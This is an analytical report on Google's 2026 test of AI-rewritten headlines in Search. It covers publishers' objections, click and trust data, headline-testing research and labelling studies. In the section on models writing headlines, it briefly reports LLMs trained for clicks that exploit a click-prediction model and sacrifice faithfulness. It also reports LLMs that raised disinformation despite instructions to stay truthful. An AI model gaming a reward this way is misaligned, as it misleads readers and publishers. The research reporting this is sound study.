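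Bastian Grimm, founder of the marketing agency Peak Ace, thought the bigger change was in why Google rewrote titles. In comments quoted by Search Engine Journal, he said earlier rewrites had mainly matched a title to a search, shortened it, or made it easier to read. In his view, the new test rewrote titles for engagement, because a model predicted that a different framing would "perform better".

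If someone searches for "Eastmere pool closed", a title for the Courier's story rewritten to match the search would be "Eastmere pool to close after council vote", which helps the reader recognise the right page. A title rewritten for engagement might be "The vote that left Eastmere's swimmers furious". This is meant to make the reader curious, and writing titles for that purpose encourages exaggeration.

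It is much less clear that Google was doing the second thing. Kutz mentioned engagement, but alongside matching titles to searches, and Google's 2012 advice to site owners shows that its interest in clicks was not new. The two known titles are mixed evidence. "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" is duller than the headline it replaced and looks like an attempt to match a search for the product's slogan. "Marketing Teams at it Again" is more of a tease, but it came from The Verge's own subheading. Grimm's description could still be right, but confirming it would require seeing the instructions Google gave the model or the measure Google used to judge success.

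### What two examples can establish

The Verge had an interest in the story, because the rewritten headlines were its own and its parent company, Vox Media, was suing Google for damages over Google's advertising business, as Hollister disclosed. This hardly affects the basic facts, because Google confirmed the test and the use of generative AI. It matters more for the choice of examples, because editors are more likely to remember and screenshot a changed headline if it is bad. The staff might not have noticed other rewrites that were accurate but dull.

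The two cases therefore can't establish an error rate, or show whether The Verge's experience was typical or whether small sites with vague titles fared better in the test than news sites did. The article's text also doesn't give the searches that produced the two titles, so it is difficult to judge how well Google met its goal of matching titles to what people were looking for.

The lack of examples from elsewhere is weak evidence of how widely the test ran. If, to use invented numbers, the test covered 1% of searches and Google changed one in ten titles within it, an editor who looked up a story would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a changed title. Over 100 such checks, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 10%. If Google assigned the test by user instead of by search, an editor outside the chosen group could check all year and find nothing. The same arithmetic applies to heise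 online's check, which covered two articles on one afternoon.

Google could answer most of these questions, because to learn anything from the experiment it would have needed to record which titles it changed, for which searches, and whether people then clicked. It gave The Verge no figures on any of this.

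## What editors, media executives and search specialists objected to

Because Google refused to give figures, its critics had only two rewritten headlines and the history of Discover to argue from. They objected in the month after The Verge's article of 20 March 2026, mostly in interviews and short posts on LinkedIn and Bluesky. Adweek, a marketing and media trade magazine, interviewed several executives in late March, some of whom it did not name.

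The objections overlap but have different remedies. A more accurate model would resolve complaints that headlines lost their meaning, but not complaints that Google rewrote them without asking publishers.

### Who spoke and who did not

Most of the critics write headlines for work or advise people who do. Search Engine Journal collected several of their posts. In one, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, called the new titles "the worst kind of slop". Hollister, who works for him, had called the same titles tame compared with those in Discover. Their parent company, Vox Media, was suing Google. Louisa Frahm is SEO director at the sports broadcaster ESPN, and Shelby Blackley manages newsroom SEO at the sports news site The Athletic, so they supervise the kind of work Google was overruling. Consultants such as Brodie Clark sell advice on search, some of which is worth less if Google ignores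 the titles their clients write. Marc McCollum, whom Adweek interviewed, works for Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites and so has a stake in how many visits they get.

These interests are a good reason to check the critics' examples, but they don't make the arguments wrong, and people who write headlines all day are also the most likely to notice when one changes.

It is doubtful that any trade body took a position. The Keyword, an online publication, reported that the News/Media Alliance, which represents thousands of US news outlets, had called on Google to disclose when it rewrites headlines and to let publishers opt out. The Keyword gave no source. It also reported that the system did not use generative AI to invent new titles, which is hard to reconcile with what Google had told The Verge. Two statements on the Alliance's own site are about the use of articles in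 AI Overviews, Google's AI-written answers above the links, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. The Alliance may well have wanted the changes The Keyword described, but it does not seem to have published a statement on headlines.

The Verge, Search Engine Journal and Columbia Journalism Review quoted no readers, although much of the argument was about readers' trust. Small local outlets were also nearly absent. Columbia Journalism Review included Andrew Bagley, a small publisher who had sued Google, but he was talking about Google's use of news in general. Local papers might have seen the matter differently from ESPN, because a paper with no SEO editor has more to gain if Google improves a weak title and is less likely to find out if Google makes a good one worse.

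### Nobody asked the publishers

Executives told Adweek that the unannounced test was an "overreach". Google had been showing the new titles for months before publishers learned of the test from The Verge.

Jessie Willms, Blackley's partner in the newsletter *WTF is SEO?*, told Columbia Journalism Review that Google had always changed how it presents content, and newsrooms had always adapted. But she said Google now went further in repackaging their work without involving them. Publishers used to give Google their content in exchange for visibility on the most valuable page on the internet, she said, but now Google takes the content, barely credits it and sends few clicks in return. That complaint fits AI Overviews better than it fits the headline test, since a retitled result still linked to The Verge.

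Google's best reply is that it runs too many live experiments, on pages from too many sites, to negotiate each one. Publishers also let Google crawl their sites knowing that it will cut and arrange what it finds. They had tolerated rule-based rewriting on those terms for more than a decade.

However, a publisher can refuse those terms only by leaving Google Search. The News/Media Alliance had already objected that Google made publishers choose between allowing AI uses of their content and being delisted. When Google called news publishers "free riders" in a submission to the UK's competition regulator, Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's president, answered that if Google really provided all the value, it would let them opt out. Her point also applies to headlines. Few newspapers could afford to leave Search, so staying is weak evidence that they accept everything Google does there.

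The objection about consent applies much more strongly to Google's secrecy than to the test itself. Asking every site would have been impractical, but Google could have announced the test in a blog post.

### The headline as an editorial decision

Hollister compared Google to a bookshop that tears the covers off the books it displays and retitles them. He wrote that The Verge spends a lot of time on headlines that are true and interesting without being clickbait, and that Google seemed to think the publication had no inherent right to market its own work that way. Unnamed executives argued to Adweek that a headline is a journalistic judgement.

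For example, editors at the invented Eastmere Courier wrote in their headline that the council had voted to shut the town's only pool after a £2m repair bill. They could have led with the children who will lose their swimming lessons, or with last year's promise to save the pool. All three headlines would be true, but each emphasizes a different part of the story, and the council would much prefer the one about the repair bill. If Google's system picks "Eastmere pool repair costs" because many people search for those words, it also determines the story's main emphasis. Nobody at Google has read the council's papers or will have to answer the council leader's complaints.

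The bookstore comparison is less convincing in other ways. A customer who buys a book with a new cover takes the wrong title home, whereas a reader who clicks on the Courier's story sees the Courier's own headline a second later. Bookshops also describe books in their own words on shelf cards, and authors rarely mind, but everyone can see that the shop wrote the cards. News roundup newsletters also describe other outlets' stories under their own names. The comparison works best as a complaint that Google's rewritten headlines look like the publisher's own. It does not show that a publisher should control every description of its work.

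Editors had already given up some of this control by writing search headlines to suit Google and the people who use it. Nick Heer of Pixel Envy described the ten links as the product of "a tense truce" between Google and search specialists. The German newsroom heise online pointed out that when a publisher supplies a different headline for search, its own staff write it, and it matches what the article says. That seems a sound answer to the argument that Google was merely replacing words written for Google, because an editor still chose the search headline, even if it is duller than the one on the page.

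Google has long encouraged newsrooms to mark which headline is meant for search. Hollister asked why it had stopped respecting that mark, a narrower complaint that Google never answered. Newsrooms that write a second headline for every story do so largely because Google asked them to, and some of that work is wasted if Google then writes a third.

Blackley told Columbia Journalism Review that "it feels almost like all control is being taken away". She was describing a wider trend, of which the headline test was the latest part. James Ball, political editor of The New World, wrote in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal that two or three years earlier Google would have backed off for fear of a backlash, and he wondered whether the media still had enough clout to make it do so. Google said in April that it had no plans to roll the feature out, but this is poor evidence that the protests worked,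 because Google had never said that it would.

### Brand voice, and a comparison with YouTube

In a LinkedIn post quoted by Search Engine Journal, Frahm wrote that in her more than ten years in news SEO, the headline had been the most prominent way to attract readers during the short period when a story is timely. It summarizes the story for them and "elevates your brand voice". If someone changes it "and facts are misrepresented", she wrote, the audience's long-term trust will suffer.

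Her point about voice is a separate one, and it holds even when the rewritten headline is accurate. From "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", a searcher learns not only about the story but also that the site knows the company well and is willing to tease it. Hollister likewise complained that the new titles ignored The Verge's editorial style. But voice matters less in search results than on a homepage, and publishers write their search titles accordingly. The Courier's search title, "Eastmere Pool Closure: Council Votes to Shut Town's Only Pool After £2m Repair Bill", could have come from any paper in the country, so it has little voice for Google to remove.

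Frahm was probably right about how repeated false headlines would affect trust, but the known Search titles were incomplete rather than false, so her point was a warning about a future version of the test. The posts and interviews contained no evidence of how readers assign blame for false headlines.

Businesses outside the news had a similar worry. EMARKETER, a market research company, warned that AI titles could keep consumers from seeing a brand's message as the brand wrote it. A shop's or bank's title may contain a price or a promise, so a rewrite could affect more than its tone of voice. In 2021, one company's title link showed an outdated price.

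Devin Emery of Morning Brew, a business news publisher, told Adweek that creators on YouTube get tools for their headlines, while publishers of text get none. Google owns YouTube, which makes the comparison harder for it to dismiss. A headline tool leaves the choice of words to the creator, but in the Search test Google chose the words, decided who would see them and kept the results.

Google can't ask every site to submit alternative titles, because Search covers pages whose owners may never have dealt with Google, whereas YouTube creators have accounts and upload their videos to it. But that difference wouldn't prevent Google from offering the option to sites that already use Search Console. Many newsrooms would probably have been glad to supply three headlines and learn which one worked best.

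### The publisher's name above Google's words

Readers misled by a search result will normally blame whoever seems to have written it. heise online said this applies to individual journalists, whose names appear on the articles. Willms said changed headlines are "extremely frustrating" for people in journalism because the public already has so many reasons to distrust news organisations. Hollister added that powerful institutions were trying to discredit the press at the time.

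Suppose Google showed the Courier's story under "Council Votes to Shut Swimming Lessons". An angry councillor would call the Courier, not Google, which could see the title and replace it. The paper's editor would not find those words in anything it had published, and might not be able to reproduce them in her own search. She could print a correction, but the paper never wrote the words she would be correcting. She could also edit the page and wait for Google to fetch it again, without knowing whether the title would change.

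Advertisers had already rewritten news headlines in Google's search ads. Axios' *Harris campaign's Google ads rewrite news headlines* (2024) reported that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign had bought ads that linked to real stories from the Guardian, Reuters, CBS News and others, but with headlines and descriptions the campaign had edited. The edits made it look as if the outlets supported her. The practice was common in commercial advertising and did not break Google's rules, but it surprised the outlets.

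Those ads carried a sponsored label, but Axios found it insufficient because it was not immediately clear that the campaign, and not the news outlet, had written the words beside the link. A useful label therefore has to tell readers who wrote the headline. A campaign edits headlines to win votes, while nobody has suggested that Google had a political purpose in shortening a review of Cluely. But the publishers were in much the same position in both cases, because someone else's words appeared with their name and a link to their site.

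Heer's scepticism is the best reply to the accountability argument. He wrote that many search results had long misrepresented their sources, and that people should not trust how Google presents them. He also thought that Google had kept up the appearance of a neutral directory. If he is right, AI titles only added to an existing problem. That makes the objection less new but hardly weakens it, because readers who take Google for a neutral directory have no reason to suspect that it wrote the headline, whether or not it used AI.

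### Meaning lost on the way

Clark wrote that in some cases the meaning of the article "was lost in the rewrite" or through changes of formatting. His objection would apply even if Google had asked permission and labelled every title. Ball went further and said the rewrites introduced errors. He was either counting omissions as errors or thinking of cases he did not describe.

The Keyword described the Cluely title more gently, saying it "preserved factual information while discarding the journalist's interpretation". This gives Google too much credit, because the tool's failure is the article's main fact, not an interpretation.

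Irony and scepticism are probably the hardest things to keep when a headline is rewritten. An analyst named Pathak raised this problem in Business Today's *After AI overview, Google tests AI headlines in search results*, one of the few reports to include someone from outside Europe and North America. In "the 'cheat on everything' AI tool", the quotation marks show that the claim is the maker's own, and the rest of the headline refutes it. A system that looks for the words that best match a search will pick the maker's slogan and leave out the refutation.

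Pathak's larger fear was that publishers would "start writing to feed the AI data rather than for humans". To protect themselves against bad rewrites, they could make every sentence near the top of an article flat and self-contained, so that no joke could be taken out of context. That would rule out lines like The Verge's subheading about marketing teams. He also thought the industry might split, with AI replacing mass-market sites that depend on search traffic while trusted publications thrive behind paywalls. That is a lot to infer from a small test of titles, and the outcome depends much more on overall search traffic.

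In Google's defence, every headline leaves something out, including those that editors write. The Verge's headline about Copilot omitted the product's new name. A fair test would compare how much readers understood from each version, but the critics had no such comparison, only two examples that a competent editor would have rejected.

### What might come next

McCollum asked Adweek whether Google would next change the opening lines and images of articles. 9to5Google called the test "a slippery slope". Hollister described the first changed headlines as a possible early warning.

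The critics had some grounds for fearing that a small change would lead to a larger one. AI headlines in Discover had gone from an experiment to a permanent feature within weeks, and Columbia Journalism Review found that Google was already testing something close to what McCollum feared. Web Guide, an experimental search tool that ranks pages with Google's Gemini model, gives each result an AI-generated description. A publisher could lose both the headline and the text under it, so a searcher would see none of the publisher's writing before deciding whether to click.

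Google drops many of its experiments, but its April statement to Columbia Journalism Review also said that it would run similar ones in future. Critics could read the statement as a concession or as a warning. Even Willms, who thought that anything eroding trust in news organisations deserved real concern, acknowledged that audience editors "sometimes" overreact when platforms change.

### The case for changing titles

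Critics said little about Google's argument, which is better than the two examples suggest. A spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review that titles closer to people's search queries would help them reach relevant pages. Another spokesperson, Ned Adriance, had told The Verge that Google wanted to improve titles across all kinds of sites, not just news sites.

An article has one title element but may answer many different searches. A parent might search for "swimming lessons cancelled Eastmere". The Courier's story explains halfway down what will happen to the lessons, but its search title mentions only the vote and the repair bill, so the parent may scroll past. If Google retitles the result "What happens to swimming lessons after Eastmere pool closes", the parent finds the answer and the Courier gets a visit it might have lost. The Courier's editors could not have matched the title to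 each search, because they had to choose one title before anyone searched.

Google could already show the passage about lessons in the snippet under the title and leave the headline alone. Searchers look at the title first, so the snippet would probably attract fewer of them, but it would not attribute words to the Courier that it did not write. Google's argument also departs from what it told site owners in 2021, that a page would generally keep the same title whatever the query.

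McCollum, despite his worry about precedent, and Tim Huelskamp of 1440, a company best known for its daily news email, both told Adweek that rewritten headlines might bring publishers more clicks. If the Courier's story gets 50,000 impressions and a new title lifts its click-through rate from 4% to 5%, the paper gains 500 visits at no cost. Huelskamp may be more open to this than newspaper executives would be, since 1440 reaches many of its readers by email.

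Better titles could bring one publisher more clicks without helping publishers overall. If Google improves all ten titles on a page of results, most searchers will still open only one or two, so one newspaper's extra clicks may come from a competitor. Total clicks rise only if better titles persuade people to open an article when they would otherwise have opened none.

The writer at Search Engine Roundtable who defended AI titles for neglected websites found AI "generally half decent" at writing them, and worried less about this use than about other uses of AI-generated text. Almost any title would be an improvement for a plumber whose every page is called "Home". The writer suggested leaving news headlines to journalists, a compromise that deserved more discussion than it got. Google would have had to decide which sites count as news, but it could have started with the simpler rule of using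 a model only where the title element is missing or plainly broken.

### What critics asked for

The critics' demands came down to four things, and none of them would have required Google to abandon AI titles.

| Demand | What Google would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce tests, and tell a site when its titles change | Individual notices could run to thousands a day for a large site |
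| Labels | Mark titles that Google wrote | Deciding which changes count |
| An opt-out | Obey a setting for a site or a single page | Handling titles that are faulty or out of date |
| Data | Report each version of a title with its impressions and clicks | Separating the effect of the title from that of the search |

A public notice would take little work, but notices about individual titles would take more because a system that tailors titles to searches may produce many for one article. A daily list in Search Console would be more useful to a newsroom than a message about each title, and it would end the manual checking that Search Engine Journal recommended.

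Google would have to decide which changes to label. If it labeled every departure from the title element, including the removal of a publication name such as "- Eastmere Courier", most results would have a label on the audits' strictest counts, and readers would soon stop noticing it. It would make more sense to label only wording that a model had composed. That rule would have covered the Copilot title. The Cluely title did more damage to its article's meaning, but the rule might have missed it because its five words were The Verge's own.

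MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026) reported in July that Google was testing controls in Search Console that let publishers keep their content out of AI-generated search features while staying visible in traditional search. An opt-out from rewritten headlines could build on these controls, but a retitled link doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is AI-generated text inside a traditional result. Google would also need to decide what to show when a site that has opted out leaves last year's date in a title. It could fall back on rule-based rewriting, which would protect publishers from new wording but not from badly shortened titles. In 2021 Danny Sullivan had suggested a more limited opt-out that would let each site protect a handful of titles for a limited time. A newsroom could have used it for its most sensitive stories, such as those a lawyer had checked.

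Meeting the demand for data would have helped publishers most, because without the data they can't tell whether to opt out. The Keyword advised them to look for articles whose click-through rate had dropped unexpectedly, but a rate can drop for many reasons, such as a rival's scoop or an AI Overview above the links. The Keyword also noted that hidden rewrites make publishers' headline tests less reliable. If the Courier changes its search title on Monday to see whether clicks rise, and Google shows some searchers a third title on Tuesday, the paper will draw the wrong conclusion.

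Counting clicks for each version would not be enough either. Suppose the Courier's own title got 400 clicks from 10,000 impressions, a rate of 4%, and Google's got 55 from 1,000, or 5.5%. Google's title could have the higher rate because Google showed it mainly to parents searching for swimming lessons, who may have been keener to read the story. A fair comparison requires showing one title or the other at random to people who made the same search. Live experiments normally work this way, so Google probably already had the figures.

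Google might object that reporting a title written for a very rare search would reveal what somebody had typed. It could avoid this by leaving out versions that only a few people saw. Some reporting of this sort is already possible. In the same week as the protests, Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, now let site owners see which of their pages its AI answers cited, and for which of the searches the AI had run. The data were only a sample and did not cover titles.

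## Whether rewritten headlines cost clicks or trust

Critics predicted that rewritten headlines would reduce visits to publishers' sites and, over time, readers' trust in them. The only report on traffic during the test came from Raptive, the advertising company whose executive Marc McCollum had spoken to Adweek. Raptive works with nearly 7,000 publishers and creators. It found no measurable change in traffic among its news publishers, although it had good reason to look for a loss.

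### Why Raptive could have missed a loss

Raptive's finding rules out a large overall loss of clicks. If Google had rewritten half of the headlines from Raptive's clients and each had lost a fifth of its clicks, the clients' search clicks would have fallen by 10%, and Raptive would have noticed. But Google called the test small, and a small test could reduce clicks on every rewritten headline without causing a visible drop in the total.

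Suppose a fictional newspaper, the Eastmere Courier, gets a million impressions a month in Google Search with a click-through rate of 5%, or 50,000 clicks. If Google shows rewritten headlines in 1% of those impressions, and the rewrites reduce clicks by 20%, the 10,000 affected impressions bring 400 clicks instead of 500. The Courier's monthly total falls by 0.2%, to 49,900 clicks.

Chance alone would typically push the monthly total up or down by about 220 clicks, and real news traffic varies much more because some months have more news. Raptive could reduce the chance variation by pooling many sites, but not the effect of anything that hit all of them, such as the spam update Google was rolling out that same week or its AI Overviews, which were already affecting how often people clicked.

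If Google told the Courier which 10,000 impressions had carried the new headlines, the editors could see that those impressions drew 400 clicks instead of the expected 500 or so. Chance typically shifts a count of that size by only about 22 clicks, so the loss would be hard to miss.

Smaller effects take more data to detect. The Courier would need about 30,000 impressions of each headline version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in CTR from 5.0% to 4.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need three months to collect that many impressions of rewritten headlines, and it would have to compare the two versions on similar searches.

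Only Google can make this comparison, because only it knows which title each searcher saw. Raptive did not know which of its clients' headlines, if any, Google had rewritten, so its finding could also reflect gains on some headlines cancelling losses on others.

The same limitation appeared in a different kind of test in November 2026. *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported on one company's experiments with changes to web pages. Most of the changes that affected how often pages appeared in Google's AI features had no clear effect on search traffic, so traffic data alone would not have shown those effects.

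### How much wording matters

The largest public collection of headline experiments comes from Upworthy, an American site that became famous for clickbait. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* reports 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015. In each one, Upworthy randomly showed visitors to its homepage one of several headlines for the same article. *When curiosity gaps backfire*, another analysis of the archive, describes an early success with a video whose original caption gave only the speaker's name and his subject, family. Upworthy's founders changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views.

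*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with more than 205 million impressions. The average click-through rate was 1.39%. One story had a rate of 0.92% under a headline about a woman whose boss tried to silence her after a rape at work, but 0.21% under a vague appeal to support the troops.

Most differences were much smaller. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, which would take the average from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Each additional positive word lowered the rate by 1.0%.

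A caching error weakens the archive somewhat. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), it affected roughly 22% of the tests, causing Upworthy's site to serve one version at a time instead of choosing one at random for each visitor. In those tests, a headline might have won because the people who visited while it was showing happened to be more interested. The error had no obvious connection to the wording, so it probably added noise to the results without creating the preference for negative words.

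The Washington Post's headline tests are closer to ordinary news. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) studied 7,371 of them from March 2021 to December 2022 and found that headlines with simpler language got more clicks. The effect was slight, with a correlation of 0.055 between the gap in simplicity and the gap in clicks (1 would be a perfect correlation), and it was even weaker at Upworthy.

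Shulman and her colleagues then gave headlines to members of the public and to professional writers, including journalists. The public paid more attention to the simple headlines, but the professionals did not. This is a problem for the critics because nearly everyone who publicly judged Google's titles writes or edits headlines for a living, and a title that seems flat to an editor may work well on other readers.

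Simple headlines aren't necessarily short, though. Length made no clear difference to clicks at the Post, and longer headlines did better at Upworthy. Neither result suggests that The Verge gained readers when Google cut its Cluely headline to five words.

None of these numbers applies directly to Search. People on a homepage are browsing, whereas someone who types "Eastmere pool closed" already wants a particular piece of news and probably cares less about an emotional word than about seeing "Eastmere" and "pool". Google's argument for matching titles to searches depends on that difference, and homepage tests can't confirm or refute it.

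### When a model writes the headline

Newsrooms have been testing AI headlines themselves. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* covers tests run from January to June 2025 by publishers who use the company's software. When tests included AI headlines, those won 27% of the time and the originals won 26%. Chartbeat, which sells a tool that suggests AI headlines, emphasizes that tests with AI headlines produced an average gain in click-through rate of 32%, compared with 6% for tests without them. But publishers chose which stories to test with AI, and they may have chosen stories with weak headlines or tried more alternatives. They also flagged the AI headlines by hand, so some may be mislabeled.

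An editor presumably approved every headline in those tests. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has tried something closer to Google's experiment, on a feed of articles and videos with about 100 million daily users. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, describe a system in which an LLM writes several headlines for each item and a second model picks one for each user. They compared several versions of it with the original headlines in a live test:

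| System | Change in CTR | Change in reading or viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| LLM trained on headlines that had drawn many clicks | −1.50% | Not reported |
| The same LLM, plus a selector that learns from clicks | +1.37% | +0.33% |
| LLM trained to write more varied headlines, plus the same selector | +2.28% | +0.60% |
| Full system, with a selector that also uses each person's interests | +2.57% | +0.87% |

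Without the selector, the LLM's headlines did worse than the originals. Most of the improvement came from the selector, which tested several headlines on real users and kept the ones that worked. Clicks may therefore depend less on how well an LLM writes headlines than on a platform's ability to test them on millions of people, which no newsroom can match.

Chen and colleagues take the longer reading time as a sign that the new headlines were not clickbait. This evidence is weaker than it looks because clicks rose more than reading time did. If Baidu measured total time, readers spent slightly less time per click than before.

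In another experiment, the researchers removed the training penalty for headlines that did not match the content. The LLM's score for predicted clicks rose from 11.38 to 12.79, while its score for faithfulness fell from 80 to 47. The experiment used stored data, so a model predicted the clicks and no real users saw the worst headlines. The LLM may partly have learned to exploit that model's mistakes, but any company that trains an LLM to write headlines using predicted clicks faces the same risk.

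A less accurate headline can get more clicks because people decide whether to click before they can check it. When Google's Discover feed showed the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", anyone who wanted the price had a good reason to tap. They learned that there was no price only after tapping, and their visits still counted toward the click-through rate. Ars Technica's accurate headline gave them less reason to open the article.

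Generating many headlines and keeping the one that gets the most clicks makes this worse. Suppose an LLM writes ten headlines for the Courier's story, nine of them accurate and one claiming that the council has banned children from swimming. If the false one gets the most clicks, every reader will then see it.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern in LLMs trained to win over simulated audiences. For social media posts, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Real people might react differently, and a social media post leaves more room for invention than a headline.

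Developers can also design rewriting systems to make headlines more engaging. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system that steers an LLM towards engaging wording with one guide and away from clickbait with another. Editors can adjust the strength of each guide to produce anything from a neutral paraphrase to a livelier headline. The kind of headline a system produces depends on what its developer rewards, and Google has not published what it rewarded in the Search test.

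A bad rewrite can also lose clicks. WordStream's page lost 37% of its clicks after Google retitled it in 2021. So even with perfect click data, publishers could not tell from clicks whether Google's titles were accurate.

### What a misleading headline does to its reader

A headline can mislead even people who read the whole article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that were true but emphasized a secondary point. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students in the first experiment read invented stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters, in which the numbers had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw a headline such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and the others saw one such as "Number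 of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, the first group averaged 58% and the second 46%.

In a second experiment, 47 students read crime reports with a photograph of one of the people involved. When the headline focused on the culprit, students felt less warmly about photographs of the victim or others on the side of justice. Headlines did not affect what students remembered of opinion pieces.

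The groups were small and the students all came from one university, so the 12-point gap is imprecise. But the study's headlines resemble Google's known Search titles more closely than the falsehoods in Discover do. Google's title "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", like the study's headlines, uses accurate words with the wrong emphasis.

Someone who clicks on Google's title for the Cluely review sees The Verge's own headline, which immediately corrects the emphasis. The students saw no second headline, so Google's title probably misleads these readers less. People who don't click miss the correction, and at a click-through rate of 5% they account for 95 of every 100 impressions. Many of them will barely have glanced at the title, but any who read it may remember it as the news.

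People lose trust in a publisher over a misleading headline only if they notice something wrong. Those who click can see that the article doesn't match the title, so they may feel cheated. Those who scroll past may believe something untrue, but they have no reason to resent the Courier unless they learn the truth elsewhere. Surveys of trust could therefore miss much of the misinformation these headlines cause.

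*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports an experiment in which clickbait headlines significantly reduced people's trust in news articles, whatever the topic or the article's position on it. If Google rewrote titles to be more tempting, publishers could lose readers' trust even when the titles were accurate. In the same experiment, adding quotations from experts made people trust articles more whether or not the articles were accurate, so trust is a poor guide to truth.

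### Whom people blame

The best-known evidence on how AI handles news is about chatbots. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with 22 media organisations in 18 countries on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Their journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Almost half the answers had a significant problem. A third had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, including invented or outdated information.

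These rates don't apply to headlines. A chatbot has to find sources, decide which are current and write a full answer, whereas a system that retitles an article already has the text. The journalists who marked the answers also worked for organisations that were or might be in dispute with AI companies over their content.

AI features in web browsers come closer to retitling because they summarise the open page. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports results that are more favourable but far from perfect. For NBC News articles, average accuracy scores ranged from 76% in Google's Chrome to 89% in Microsoft's Edge. A headline is much shorter than a summary, so there are fewer chances to make mistakes but also less room for detail that would correct a misleading phrase.

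When AI gets the news wrong, people appear to blame more than one party. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported a BBC finding that people of all ages held the cited source at least partly responsible for errors in AI summaries. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still held media brands directly responsible.

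Publishers may be in a worse position in Search than either survey suggests. An AI summary looks like the AI company's work, with the BBC or the Courier named as its source, but a retitled search result looks like the Courier's own headline, so a reader has no one else to blame for it.

However, people answering a survey about AI errors already know that AI made a mistake, while a searcher who sees a dull or slightly misleading title doesn't know that there was a mistake or that AI made it. The surveys support the critics on who gets the blame, but they can't show how often a rewritten title leads people to blame anyone.

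### The trouble with labels

Publishers have a clear reason for demanding labels, because readers rarely recognise AI text without cues and experience, according to research reviewed in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

But a label can also lower belief in a true story. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. People wrote half and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers varied which headlines carried a label, and asked participants either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they were to share them.

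Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, roughly a third of the 9.33-point drop from labelling a false headline as false. The AI label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines, whether people or ChatGPT had written them.

When the headlines had no labels, participants rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones, so at least some of the distrust came from the label rather than the writing. ChatGPT had worked from the full text of each article, which a system for retitling search results could also do.

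The second experiment tested why the label lowered ratings. One group read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. A second group read that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had no significant effect on ratings in the first two groups. In the third, it lowered ratings about as much as it did when participants read no explanation, which suggests that people who see an unexplained label assume AI did everything.

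If Google put "AI-generated" beside a title it had rewritten for the Courier's story, some searchers would wrongly conclude that the Courier had used AI to report on the council meeting. The label the paper had asked for would then reduce trust in reporting that its own staff had done.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant drop in general trust in news or journalists from labelling headlines, and no effect on the unlabelled headlines nearby. They showed the headlines without naming any outlet, so they could not measure how a label affects a publisher that readers know. Readers' familiarity with the Courier might protect it from the effects of a label, or the label might damage its reputation.

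In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read a fictional outlet's articles, which AI had edited or largely written. The articles carried no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed paragraph. The detailed version lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe. The single line did neither, though with only 40 participants the study could easily have missed a small effect. Both disclosures made people more likely to check the article's source. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version even though it lowered trust, so asking people which label they want is a poor way to find out which one serves the publisher.

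Who makes the disclosure also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when the disclosure was mandatory. In Search, Google would be disclosing its own use of AI, but next to the Courier's name. If readers understood that, they might trust Google less, which could help explain why Google has not volunteered a label.

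A label such as "Title written by Google" would therefore probably serve publishers better than "AI-generated", because it identifies who wrote the title without implying anything about the article. Google could let people tap the label to see the original headline, which is similar to what several of Prajod's participants asked for. It is unclear whether searchers would notice or understand the label. No label will fully undo the effect of a misleading title, because people can know who wrote a claim and still remember it as true.

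### A trial that would test both predictions

Google could test how rewritten headlines affect both clicks and trust in one experiment by randomly assigning Search users to four groups. Its system would write a new title in advance for every qualifying result, whichever group the searcher was in. Google would then compare the same kinds of pages and searches across all four groups.

| Group | What people see | What the group helps to measure |
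|---|---|---|
| 1 | The title Google would have shown without AI | The starting point |
| 2 | The AI title, without a label | The effect of the rewrite |
| 3 | The AI title, labelled "AI-generated" | The cost of a vague label |
| 4 | The AI title, labelled "Title written by Google" | Whether naming Google protects the publisher |

Each person would stay in one group for several weeks, since trust probably changes through repeated experience rather than a single bad headline. All the results on a page would get the same treatment, so that Google would not count clicks one paper took from another as a gain.

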